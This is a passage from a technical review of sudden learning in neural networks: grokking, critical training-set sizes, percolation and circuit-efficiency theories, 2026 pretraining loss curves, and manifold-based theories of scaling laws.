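The removals show that trained networks rely on most of these features. They are weaker evidence that the features caused the earlier drop, because the networks in the table had already learned their tasks, as their low starting losses show. Many quiet features also became harder to read again after the transition, so the largest runs may solve the tasks with different representations.

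### A threshold in an artificial language

A theory of sudden learning should predict where the jump occurs. Lubana and colleagues tried to build such a theory using an invented language with a grammar, 900 entities (such as "man" or "telephone") and 18,000 properties (such as "tall" or "walk"), split equally among ten classes. An entity could take properties only from its own class, and the language linked it to a random 15% of them. They trained a GPT-style transformer to write sentences freely, unscramble shuffled sentences, and write sentences containing given words.

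Lubana and colleagues generated new sentences for every training step, so the amount of data grew with the number of steps. They also kept the learning rate constant, which removes the distortion that Hoffmann and colleagues had found in measurements taken partway through a run. A plot of one run can therefore reasonably be read as a learning curve for a single pass over the data. They averaged all results over three runs.

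The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its score on which subjects, verbs and objects go together rose from almost zero to perfect. The loss dropped sharply at the same time, so this jump also shows up in a continuous measure. Unscrambling improved suddenly soon afterwards. The change looked smoother in the loss on all tasks combined, which Lubana and colleagues attribute to averaging.

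The model took much longer to learn which adjectives suit which entities. Its score stayed a little above 10%, the level a model reaches by writing grammatical sentences and choosing among ten classes at random. After about 10,000 steps, the score began to rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, and reached 30% to 35%. Memorising the pairs in the training sentences would have given about 15%, or 20% at most, so the model must have inferred pairs it had never seen together. On this measure, generalisation started at a fairly definite point but then grew slowly.

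Lubana and colleagues explain that starting point with percolation, the theory of when links between points join them into one large cluster. They treat entities and properties as two sets of points, and link an entity to a property if the two are paired in the data. Suppose a man and a lawyer are both linked to "walk", and the man is also linked to "tall". A path then runs from the lawyer to "tall", and a model that follows such paths can infer that a lawyer may be tall even if it has never seen the two paired. With few links, the points form many small clusters and most such inferences are impossible.

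A short calculation gives the threshold. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and p the share of possible pairs that have a link. Each entity has about pK links and each property about pE. Going from one entity to its properties and on to their entities reaches about p²EK entities. If that number is below 1, the chain soon dies out. If it is above 1, the chain keeps growing until it covers a large part of the graph. The threshold is therefore

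p = 1/√(EK)

which corresponds to √(EK) linked pairs. For one class in the experiment, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. Four times as many properties would double the number of links needed.

The onset of a large cluster is a transition in the strict sense, because it sharpens without limit as the graph grows. But the cluster grows continuously from zero size, so percolation theory predicts a bend in the learning curve rather than a jump. The slow rise after 10,000 steps has that shape. When Lubana and colleagues added more descriptive properties, the rise came later but kept its shape, while the model learned the rules about subjects, verbs and objects as early as before. They report that the theory predicts how much later the rise comes.

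The formula doesn't give the training step at which the rise begins. The language links 15% of the possible pairs in each class, about sixty times the threshold, so the full set of links is connected from the start. Only the set of links the model has learned so far could cross the threshold during training, and its size depends on how fast the model learns. The theory also requires the researcher to know the hidden structure in advance, which is easy for an invented language and hard for English.

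### Grokking in pretraining

Neither experiment shows grokking as Power and colleagues defined it, in which a network fits a fixed training set long before it generalises. The models of Naidu and colleagues did badly on both training and test examples until the loss fell, because no example was repeated. Large language models are also trained on much of their text once or a few times in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text, so they are unlikely to have a long period of perfect training scores and poor test scores.

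However, a model that reads each text only once can still meet the same fact many times. In the invented language, the same pair of entity and property could come up repeatedly without any sentence being repeated. The model memorised the pairs it had met and later began to infer others, which resembles grokking in every way except that the examples did not need to repeat. The same could happen in pretraining, because thousands of different documents state the same fact or use the same rule. The change from memorising to inferring would probably come early for common facts and late for rare ones, and the average loss would not reveal either change.

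Grokking in pretraining is hard to detect from the usual loss curves. A researcher would have to follow one group of related facts through a single run and measure the loss on two sets of statements: those that appeared in the training text, and those that follow from them but never appeared. Grokking would show up as a sudden fall in the second loss after the first had levelled off. Even a clear result would only show a jump over training steps. To find a critical training-set size, the researcher would have to repeat the run with different amounts of text on the same subject.

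Changes in a model's text are weaker evidence. Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict one character at a time in a small collection of Shakespeare. Early in training, the lengths of its words and the numbers of correct and incorrect words changed abruptly, but the training and validation losses showed no matching break. Hong and Hong regard these statistics as continuous, but a five-letter word counts as correct only if all five letters fit. The scoring objection therefore applies to these statistics much as it does to exact-match tests. The result also covers only changes over training steps, in one small model trained on one small corpus.

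### The 2026 record of pretraining loss

Until 22 November 2026, outsiders had test scores for the largest models but few comparable measurements of loss. That day, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's log-perplexity measurements for models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity is another name for the loss used in the language-model studies of the previous section. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over all tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

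METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to loss against release date for 13 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. All were tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own software. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

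The size of the change depends on the fit. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, and finds no matching break in two indexes that combine many tests of ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that the held-out set is small and says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which would affect comparisons with the oldest models. He still doubts that the bend is a measurement artefact. A change in tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could hardly explain a bend in 2026.

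Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. Figures from Kaplan's post, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), show how much this matters. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137.

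These figures add a third explanation for sudden skills, besides all-or-nothing scoring and real jumps in loss. The developer may have given a new model a different kind of training after pretraining, which let it solve problems that its predecessor could not. Such a gain can be large and quick, but it doesn't show the shape of the learning curve in pretraining.

### Calendar time and training-set size

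The bend in February 2026 is a change in how fast OpenAI's models improved from one release to the next. Successive models can differ in size, data, design and compute all at once, so a bend in their losses over time does not necessarily mean that any learning curve bends.

A smooth scaling law can still produce an abrupt change in how fast loss falls over time. Suppose the loss above its floor is proportional to C^(−α), where C is effective computation, meaning actual computation multiplied by any efficiency gains from better data and methods. The logarithm of that loss then falls α times as fast as log C grows. If C doubles every year and then starts to grow 128-fold a year, log C grows seven times as fast, because 128 is 2⁷, and so the logarithm of the loss falls seven times as fast. The scaling law hasn't changed, and a plot of that loss against C on logarithmic axes would still be a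 straight line.

Something like this may have happened. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of accumulated research almost at once, followed by several increases in computation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw offers this as the default explanation until a better one is found, not as an established fact. It fits the list of models well, since by Mowshowitz's reading pretraining loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

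Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, newer text cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains are independent, together they cut it by a factor of about 44. Better text can therefore lower a model's loss considerably without adding more examples. The comparison used test scores from small models, so the factors for OpenAI's models may be quite different.

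Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would show whether the bend remains after accounting for larger training runs. But training computation combines model size with the amount of text, and improvements in data and methods could still shift the points. To test for a sudden drop in the learning curve, OpenAI would have to train the same design on several amounts of the same kind of text, spaced closely enough to show how wide any drop is.

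## Grokking experiments and the minimum training set

Training a frontier language model repeatedly on different fractions of its data would be very expensive, but one chip can train a small network on a table of modular arithmetic in minutes. The researcher also knows exactly which rule the network has to find. Several groups have therefore trained networks on different fractions of the same table. Smaller fractions make grokking slower, and below some fraction the networks never generalise in the time allowed. It is harder to tell whether that fraction is a real minimum or whether the networks would have generalised with more training.

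### Less data, longer training

Power and colleagues measured training time most closely on the composition of permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so the composition table has 14,400 entries. When the training set was 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point (144 examples) raised the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40% to 50%. At that rate, a network needs five to eight times as many steps at 25% as at 30%. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, fell slightly as the set shrank. Over a range of training set sizes, the networks still reached 100% held-out accuracy, but they took longer with less data.

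They also compared a dozen operations, training for at most 100,000 steps. Operations that give the same answer when x and y are swapped, such as x + y, tended to need less data than similar ones that don't, such as x − y. One operation, x³ + xy² + y, never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table. On the permutation task, training with weight decay took less than half the data needed with most other changes to the training method. All these minimum fractions depend on the step limit.

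Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how the time depends on several settings at once. The tasks were addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Kataria combined three network widths, four data fractions (30%, 50%, 70% and 97%), four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, which makes 384 configurations across the two tasks. Of these, 28 broke down during training, and 297 reached 95% held-out accuracy within 150,000 steps. For those 297 runs, the fitted time was

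T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width, D the fraction of the table, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data cuts the time by a factor of about 4.1, while doubling the width cuts it by only 1.2. The formula explains 73% of the variation in log T.

Kataria ran each configuration from only one set of random starting weights. Repeating ten of them five times each gave a typical variation of 8%, although one of the fastest varied by 68% and failed to grok in one run of five. This noise affects a slope fitted to 297 runs less than it affects any single run, and the exponent stayed between −1.88 and −2.15 when Kataria changed the accuracy threshold for generalising. The choice of runs is a bigger weakness, because the fit uses only four data fractions, none below 30%, and leaves out 59 runs that had not generalised by the time limit. If most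 of those runs had little data, the true dependence is steeper.

Kataria's power law describes training time, not error. If all runs stop at the same number of steps, the learning curve still has a cliff, as in the earlier division example. Training every run 4.1 times longer would halve the number of examples at which the cliff occurs, without making it any less steep.

A minimum training-set size exists only if the training time needed to generalise becomes infinite at some positive size. Under Kataria's power law, the time is finite at every fraction of the data, so longer training keeps moving the cliff and there is no minimum. The same holds if the time grows exponentially as the data shrink, as *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) reports. In that case, at the rate Power and colleagues measured, each tenfold increase in training steps would lower the cliff by about six percentage points.

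The measurements don't fit a single formula. The times that Power and colleagues report for training on 25% to 30% of the permutation table correspond to an exponent of about −10, five times as steep as Kataria's. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the spectral power of networks (the strength of their periodic components) grew at a rate roughly proportional to the 4.28th power of the training fraction, though this is based on only three fractions. Near a true minimum, the curve should keep getting steeper as data become scarce, but a fast exponential can look much the same over a short range.

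Well above the minimum, extra data eventually stop helping. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) describes networks that failed to reach 50% accuracy on modular addition with 1,000 or 1,500 examples. Past the critical size, more data cut the training steps they needed to generalise from 3,500 to 500, about as many as memorising the examples takes. More data can even hurt when the training budget is fixed. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) recounts experiments on parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) in which networks generalised from smaller training sets but failed to learn from a larger one in time.

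### Counting constraints

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, gave a reason to expect a true minimum training set. They studied ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, treating 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same example, which leaves 55 examples. Their network gives each number k a list of adjustable values, its embedding E(k). It adds the two embeddings and passes the total to a decoder, which produces the answer. If 6 + 8 is in the training set and E(5) + E(9) equals E(6) + E(8), the decoder receives the same input for both sums, so it gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it.

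Training can create such equalities. If two training examples have the same answer, and the decoder always gives different answers for different inputs, then to fit both examples, the embeddings in one must have the same sum as those in the other. Each equality is a linear equation. With enough of these equations, the embeddings must lie evenly spaced along a line, E(k) = a + k·b, and the network adds correctly everywhere. With too few, other arrangements fit the training set equally well, and training does not favour the correct one.

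Counting equations gives a rough estimate of the threshold. Along any one dimension, ten embeddings are unknown and a and b stay free, so fixing the rest takes eight independent equations. A training set of n examples that covers s different sums supplies at most n − s equations. A random choice of 22 of the 55 examples covers 13 or 14 sums on average, which leaves at most eight or nine equations. Those 22 examples are 40% of the total, the same fraction at which Liu and colleagues' full theory places the threshold. In trained networks, the time to reach evenly spaced embeddings also changed sharply at about 40%.

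Their theory also predicts how long grokking takes. In a simplified model, the slowest-settling part of the embeddings shrinks as e^(−λ₃t), where λ₃ is a number computed from the training set, so the time to grok varies as 1/λ₃. Below the threshold, λ₃ is usually zero, which makes the time infinite. Above it, λ₃ grows on average with the amount of data. Real networks followed the predicted trend but not the exact times.

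Based on this count, the critical fraction should probably shrink on larger tables. Each additional number adds one unknown embedding and two possible sums, so the examples needed grow roughly in proportion to p, the number of numbers in the table, while the table grows as p². A threshold of 40% at p = 10 is therefore no reason to expect 40% at p = 100.

### The cost of memorising

Below the threshold that Liu and colleagues describe, the data don't determine the right representation. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that a network can fail to generalise even with much more data than this, because it can fit the training set with smaller weights by memorising it.

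1. A network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. Even when every training answer is right, larger logits make the network more confident and lower its loss, so training keeps pushing the weights up.
2. Weight decay pushes them down. It adds a penalty of (λ/2)·P² to the loss, where P is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
3. Two mechanisms inside the network, or circuits, can fit the training set. One memorises the examples and the other computes the general rule. The circuit that produces the same logits from a smaller norm is more efficient, and training can lower the total loss by moving weight to it.
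4. The memorising circuit has to store every new example, so the norm it needs, P_mem(n), grows with n. The general rule already gives the right answer for new examples, so the norm it needs, P_gen, stays the same.
5. For a handful of examples, memorising is cheaper. The two costs cross at the critical training-set size, where P_mem(n) = P_gen.

When the training set is well above the critical size, the network memorises first, because it learns the memorising circuit faster. It then slowly shifts weight to the circuit that implements the general rule, and groks. Further training doesn't help if the training set is well below the critical size, because memorising still has the smaller weight-decay penalty. Changing the strength of weight decay scales the penalties on both circuits by the same factor, so it should change how long grokking takes but not the critical size.

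Varma and colleagues first tested their explanation in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training set. The simulation learned only how strongly to weight each table, and it still showed delayed generalisation. When the general table needed larger weights than the other to produce the same output, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the delay disappeared.

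They then measured the norm needed to memorise and the norm needed for the general rule in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, whose table has 12,769 entries. To isolate memorising, they gave the training examples random answers, which no rule can predict. To isolate the general rule, they trained on large fractions of the table and kept only networks whose logits came almost entirely from the known trigonometric method for modular addition. For a given logit, only the norm needed to memorise rose with n. Both norms varied a lot between runs, so the critical size probably does too.

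Varma and colleagues' boldest prediction was what they call ungrokking. A network that has already learned the rule should lose it if training continues on a subset smaller than the critical size, even though every example in the subset agrees with the rule. As predicted, held-out accuracy after the continued training was high for larger subsets and close to zero for smaller ones, with a sharp change in between. The results were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, and similar on other tasks.

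Ungrokking is better evidence for a real minimum than any run from scratch. A new network that fails to generalise may only need more training, so stopping early makes the critical size look too large. In ungrokking, the network starts with the rule. If it loses the rule, more training would not have helped a new network either, provided both end up in the same state. Stopping an ungrokking run early makes the critical size look too small, because the network may not have finished losing the rule. The two kinds of experiment can therefore bracket the true value.

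Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and generalise only partly when the training set is close to the critical size, where the circuits are about equally efficient. They call this semi-grokking. They ran ten networks at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least 6 of the 200 clearly ended at an intermediate accuracy, such as 83%. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of passes through the training set before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the partial cases would have reached full accuracy with longer training. Stable mixtures are therefore possible but rare, and some of the six may have been slow cases of ordinary grokking.

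Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account depends on weight decay, although networks can grok without it, as in the original division experiment. They suspect that gradient descent also tends towards small weights, but less strongly. They also point out that the sharp change depends on having no circuits of intermediate efficiency between an inefficient memorising circuit and an efficient general one. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. If each has its own critical training set size, the average error could fall smoothly, as it does in the measurements on text.

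### Generalising below the threshold

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, tested whether help from another network can replace missing examples. They trained one-layer transformers on modular addition and subtraction and saw no grokking with 25% of the table or less. They then used a network that had grokked arithmetic modulo 113 from 35% of its table to teach a new network arithmetic modulo 107. The new network learned from its own examples and from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible answers, a method called distillation. With 20% of the table, the new network failed to generalise on its own in 30,000 iterations but generalised quickly with the teacher.

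A critical size is thus the number of ordinary labelled examples that a particular training method requires. The teacher's probabilities contain information about the operation that the correct answer alone does not. Singh and colleagues say networks cannot generalise from less than 25% of the table without this information. Varma and colleagues trained for far longer and achieved generalisation with only 12% to 16% of the table for addition modulo 113, so the 25% threshold depends partly on training time.

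Singh and colleagues also found that the weight norm kept rising while their networks grokked, which they take as evidence against explanations based on shrinking weights. This counts against *Omnigrok*, where grokking depends on a mismatch between how training loss and test loss vary with the weight norm. It is weaker evidence against the circuit efficiency explanation, which compares the norms that two circuits need to produce the same logits. The total norm can rise while the circuit that needs the smaller norm replaces the other, as long as the logits rise too.

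The minimum varies widely between experiments:

| Task | Training | Fraction of the table | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition of 0 to 9 | small toy network | threshold at about 40% | Liu and colleagues |
| Composition of permutations | up to 500,000 steps | generalises at 25% to 30%, with steeply rising times | Power and colleagues |
| Addition modulo 113 | millions of passes | some runs generalise at 12% to 16% | Varma and colleagues |
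| Addition and subtraction modulo 107 | up to 30,000 iterations | no generalisation at 25% or below | Singh and colleagues |
| Addition modulo p, from 53 to 397 | up to 40,000 steps | boundary at about 39% to 42% | Bi and colleagues |

The minimum number of training examples for modular addition depends on the network as well as the training time. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) finds that wider transformers reach nearly perfect accuracy from fewer examples. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the table for addition modulo 97 as training data, because with larger fractions its networks generalise without the delay.

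### Testing for a true transition

Bi and colleagues tested for a transition on addition modulo p. Their test needs an order parameter, a quantity that is small on one side of a transition and large on the other. Zhao argues that an order parameter is most convincing when it is something other than the accuracy that the transition is supposed to explain.

Bi and colleagues used the concentration of a late layer's activity in its five main directions of variation, which they defined as

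m = log(share of the variance in the five largest directions ÷ share in all the others)

They averaged m over the end of each run. For each p and training fraction f, they then looked at the spread of m across the 50 runs, using a ratio that the physicist Kurt Binder introduced for magnets:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets mean an average over the 50 runs. Multiplying every m by the same number leaves U unchanged, so U depends on the shape of the distribution and not on its scale. At a true transition, the shape should be the same for every system size, and so curves of U against f for different p should cross at one value of f. If they cross at scattered or steadily drifting points, there is no common boundary.

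The first sweep, with 13 primes from 53 to 251, put the crossing at f = 0.390. A finer sweep, with six primes from 149 to 397, put it at 0.418, and the spread of the crossings narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019. Bi and colleagues found no significant drift with p in either sweep. But they kept only the main cluster of crossings, so the quoted spread understates how much the crossings vary.

Next they tested whether the scatter between runs keeps growing as p increases. They took the largest variance of m for each p, multiplied it by the number of runs, and fitted two formulas to these peaks. One was a power of p, which grows without limit, and the other was proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for fits with smaller squared error and fewer constants. Both formulas have two constants, so the difference in AIC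 depended only on the errors. The power law fitted better, with an AIC lower by 11.4 in the first sweep and by 16.8 in the second.

A difference of 16.8 normally counts as very strong evidence, but the second sweep has only six primes. With one peak per prime, that difference means the levelling formula's squared error was about 16 times as large. The levelling formula is also a weak alternative, because the curve 1 − e^(−bp) can never rise faster than in proportion to p. It fits badly whenever the peaks grow faster than that over the measured range, even if they would level off later. Bi and colleagues call it a minimal alternative and don't claim to have ruled out every kind of crossover.

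They could not determine whether the transition is first order, with m jumping at the boundary, or continuous. For the two largest primes, the lowest value of U was negative, and extrapolating it to infinite p gave −0.67 ± 0.11, which physicists would read as a hint of a jump. But a jump should also split the runs near the boundary into a low-m group and a high-m group, and the distributions had a single peak. Another standard check, trying to bring the curves for all p onto one curve, gave unreliable results.

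### What to enlarge and what to measure

Grokking has no natural system size, so Bi and colleagues chose p, because a larger p enlarges the task while the network stays the same. They expect the fixed network's limited capacity to matter eventually as p grows. Their fixed limit of 40,000 steps is a more immediate problem. With 512 examples per step and 40% of the table used for training, it allows more than 10,000 passes through the training set at p = 53 but only about 325 at p = 397. Larger tables may need a smaller training fraction, as the count of equations suggests, but they also get fewer passes. These opposite effects could partly explain a boundary that stays near 0.4. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives another reason to expect a constant fraction, proving that a network in the kernel regime needs one. Running the same sweep with ten times as many steps would show how much the boundary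 depends on the limit.

Other researchers enlarge the network instead. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) varies the width and measures how the largest bursts in the gradients grow with network size N, as N^D. The exponent D rises gradually during training, from about 0.90 before grokking to 1.20 after it. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), D passes through 1 near the moment of grokking on two tasks, falling for addition modulo 59 and rising for the logical operation XOR. Both papers study a change over training time, so they don't settle whether a learning curve drops sharply at some training-set size.

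Bi and colleagues treat the order parameter m as always positive, but its formula allows negative values. If the activity were spread evenly over all 128 directions, the first five would hold about 4% of the variance and m would be −3.2. The value of m is zero when the first five directions hold half of the variance, and counting three or ten directions instead would move that zero point. The ratio U depends on where zero lies because it is calculated from m itself, not from the distance of m from its average. Bi and colleagues found similar crossings with three directions and a weaker separation with ten.

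The timing of the measurement may also matter. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that a network's embeddings keep getting simpler for 10,000 steps or more after it generalises, so measuring them at the moment of grokking can overstate their final complexity by a factor of three to five. Bi and colleagues waited at least 5,000 steps after grokking before stopping a run early, and they required m to be steady. But networks near the boundary grok late and have less time left before the limit, so some of the variation in m there may reflect how recently a network grokked. Truong measured a different quantity, so the finding is a reason to check Bi and colleagues' measurements but doesn't refute them.

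Power and colleagues point out that multiplication modulo p is addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed, apart from the entries that contain zero. A network starting from arbitrary symbols should therefore need nearly the same fraction of the data for training on both. In an earlier analysis, Bi and colleagues got 0.411 for addition and 0.431 for multiplication, so differences of about 0.02 in the measured boundary are probably not meaningful. Subtraction came out at 0.465, in line with the earlier finding that it takes more data than addition.

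Even if the transition is real, it is a transition in m. Networks generalise on only one side of the boundary, so the error must also change near it. However, Bi and colleagues did not test how the width of the drop in error changes with p.

### Learning the symmetries of addition

In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) studied what a network learns when it groks. They tracked two properties of modular addition: commutativity, x + y = y + x, and associativity, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). Commutativity is an invariance as defined earlier, since swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged. Associativity requires the answers to several sums to be consistent with each other.

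The measure of violations compares the probabilities that the network assigns to each answer along two routes that should agree, such as x + y and y + x. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. In a typical run, the network first memorised its training examples. The violations then fell and held-out accuracy rose to 100%. The embeddings settled into a regular geometric pattern only afterwards. Across 20 runs per task, networks whose violations were below a characteristic level had perfect accuracy and those above it did not, although the dividing line was somewhat blurred. The same pattern appeared for shortest distances in graphs, where distances along a shortest path must add up, and for comparisons, where a < b and b < c must give a < c.

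Part of this relationship is automatic, because a network that answers every sum correctly and confidently has no violations. But a network that gives the same answer to every sum also satisfies both properties, so the correlation can't show that learning the symmetries causes generalisation.

Hwang and Park's intervention is stronger evidence. They added the symmetry violations to the training loss, so that training directly penalised them, and the network generalised sooner on all three kinds of task. On modular addition without weight decay, with 80% of the table used for training, the time to generalise fell by up to a factor of 100. But the added term may also act as extra data. If it includes pairs outside the training set, training on 3 + 5 also provides information about 5 + 3. With 80% of the table, swapping the inputs extends the known answers to about 96%.

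The soft threshold is a level that the violations reach during training, not a number of examples, so it doesn't by itself explain the critical training-set size. The experiment does show that the networks acquired the symmetries at about the same time as they generalised. This is hardly surprising in modular addition, because the invariances are almost equivalent to the rule. Adding 1 to x and subtracting 1 from y leaves the sum unchanged, so a network that respects this invariance needs only one example for each answer, as with the division table.

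### Which examples, not only how many

Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, found training sets that contain almost the whole table but still prevent generalisation. They used a kernel method that learns features without a neural network. It fits the training examples while holding a similarity measure fixed, finds the input directions that most change its predictions, adjusts the measure to emphasise them, and repeats. The method shows delayed generalisation on modular arithmetic, and for addition modulo 61 a random half of the table is enough for perfect accuracy.

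They then trained it on every entry except the 61 doubles, such as 4 + 4. Although this was 98% of the table, the method got every double wrong when it used the Gaussian kernel, a common choice. When they moved a single random example from the training set to the test set, its accuracy rose to 98%. Removing any number of mirrored pairs, such as 3 + 5 together with 5 + 3, did not help.

The original training set contains the mirror image of every example. A likely explanation is that the method learns this swap symmetry and stops there, but the symmetry can't determine the answer for a double, which is its own mirror image. Removing one example breaks the symmetry of the training set, and the method goes on to find the other symmetries.

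The effect is not always this strong. With a second kernel, the quadratic, accuracy was 62% after removing 100 random examples and 91% after removing 200. The removed examples become part of the test, so after 100 removals the method would score 62% if it got those 100 right and all 61 doubles still wrong. For multiplication, the Gaussian kernel needed about 20 removals instead of one.

These results come from kernel machines on artificial splits, and a random training set will almost never be perfectly symmetric. Still, a critical training-set size applies to random samples. A model can generalise when trained on a random half of the table yet fail when trained on 98% of it chosen another way, because the right examples are missing or, more oddly, because there is one example too many.

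## Theories that predict a power law

Varma and colleagues suggested that a network that needs many circuits could have a separate critical size for each, so that its average error falls smoothly. A power law can also arise in a task with no critical sizes. Theories of both kinds fit many of the same learning curves, so a smooth curve rarely shows which kind is right.

### Filling a manifold

A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, but most such lists look like static. Realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the position of an object or the direction of the light, so they lie on something like a curved surface inside the 10,000-dimensional space of all such lists. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and its dimension d is the number of independent directions along it.

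*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derives a power law from the distance between a new input and the nearest training example.

1. Spread n examples evenly over the manifold. Halving the typical gap takes twice as many examples along each of the d directions, or 2^d times as many in total, so the gap shrinks as n^(−1/d).
2. Suppose that the network fits every training example exactly, and that both its output and the correct answer vary smoothly. The two can't drift far apart over a short distance, so the loss falls at least as fast as n^(−1/d).
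3. The loss usually falls faster than that. It is zero at the training example and can't go below zero, so close by it grows at least as the square of the distance, which gives an exponent of 2/d. If the network in effect joins neighbouring examples with straight lines, its output is wrong by an amount proportional to the square of the distance. The squared error then grows as the fourth power, and the exponent is 4/d.

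The exponent 4/d is 0.5 for d = 8 and 0.1 for d = 40, so a manifold with a few dozen dimensions is enough to give exponents as small as those measured in practice.

Bahri and colleagues call this regime resolution-limited, because more data let the network resolve finer detail. They contrast it with a variance-limited regime, in which the network has far fewer weights than there are training examples. Such a network can't fit every example, and more data only reduce the random error in its weights. The gap between its loss and the lowest loss it can reach falls as 1/n, whatever the dimension of the data. Networks with about 1,000 weights had exponents close to 1 on several datasets, across different network designs and loss functions.

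Bahri and colleagues tested the 4/d rule by generating artificial data with a known d, labelling it with a randomly weighted network, and training a second network on the result. The exponents matched 4/d closely. The relation was much less clear on standard image collections, where d has to be estimated.

Two further experiments suggest that the exponent depends mainly on the inputs. Merging the 100 classes of a dataset of small photographs into fewer, broader classes did not visibly change the exponent, but adding random noise to small photographs like these changed it strongly. If the exponent does depend mainly on the inputs, reducing the manifold's dimension should make the curve steeper, which is one reason to expect that building symmetry into a network will help.

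### Learning components in order

The same argument is more exact for kernel regression. Every kernel has basic patterns, called eigenfunctions, and the function to be learned is a weighted sum of them. For a typical smooth kernel on a circle, the patterns are waves of increasing frequency. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the kernel favours it. From a few examples, kernel regression recovers mainly the components with large eigenvalues, and it needs more data for the others.

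Bahri and colleagues assume that the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−(1+r)) and that the target contains each pattern in proportion to its eigenvalue, on average. As a rough approximation, n examples are enough to learn the n patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The remaining loss is the sum of i^(−(1+r)) over all i above n, which is proportional to n^(−r). A more careful calculation gives the same exponent. They confirmed the relation on handwritten digits, using models that keep a fixed set of random features and learn only how to weight them.

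The manifold's dimension also affects the eigenvalues in the spectral theory. On a manifold of dimension d, the i-th eigenvalue of a kernel with t continuous derivatives must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)). If the eigenvalues fall no faster than that, the learning curve has an exponent of t/d. The spectral theory is therefore better seen as a solvable case of the geometric theory than as an independent explanation.

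Its weakness is that the kernel is fixed. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* points out that language models learn representations of syntax and meaning during training, so a theory with fixed features offers limited guidance about these models.

### A sum of many steps

A smooth curve can also be the sum of many abrupt improvements. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied the simplest learner that behaves this way. Each example has a single feature, such as a word, and the learner gets it right only if it has seen that feature before. If feature k has probability p_k, the expected error after n examples is

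error = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n

because the learner makes a mistake when feature k comes up in the test, with probability p_k, after failing to appear in any of the n examples, with probability (1 − p_k)^n.

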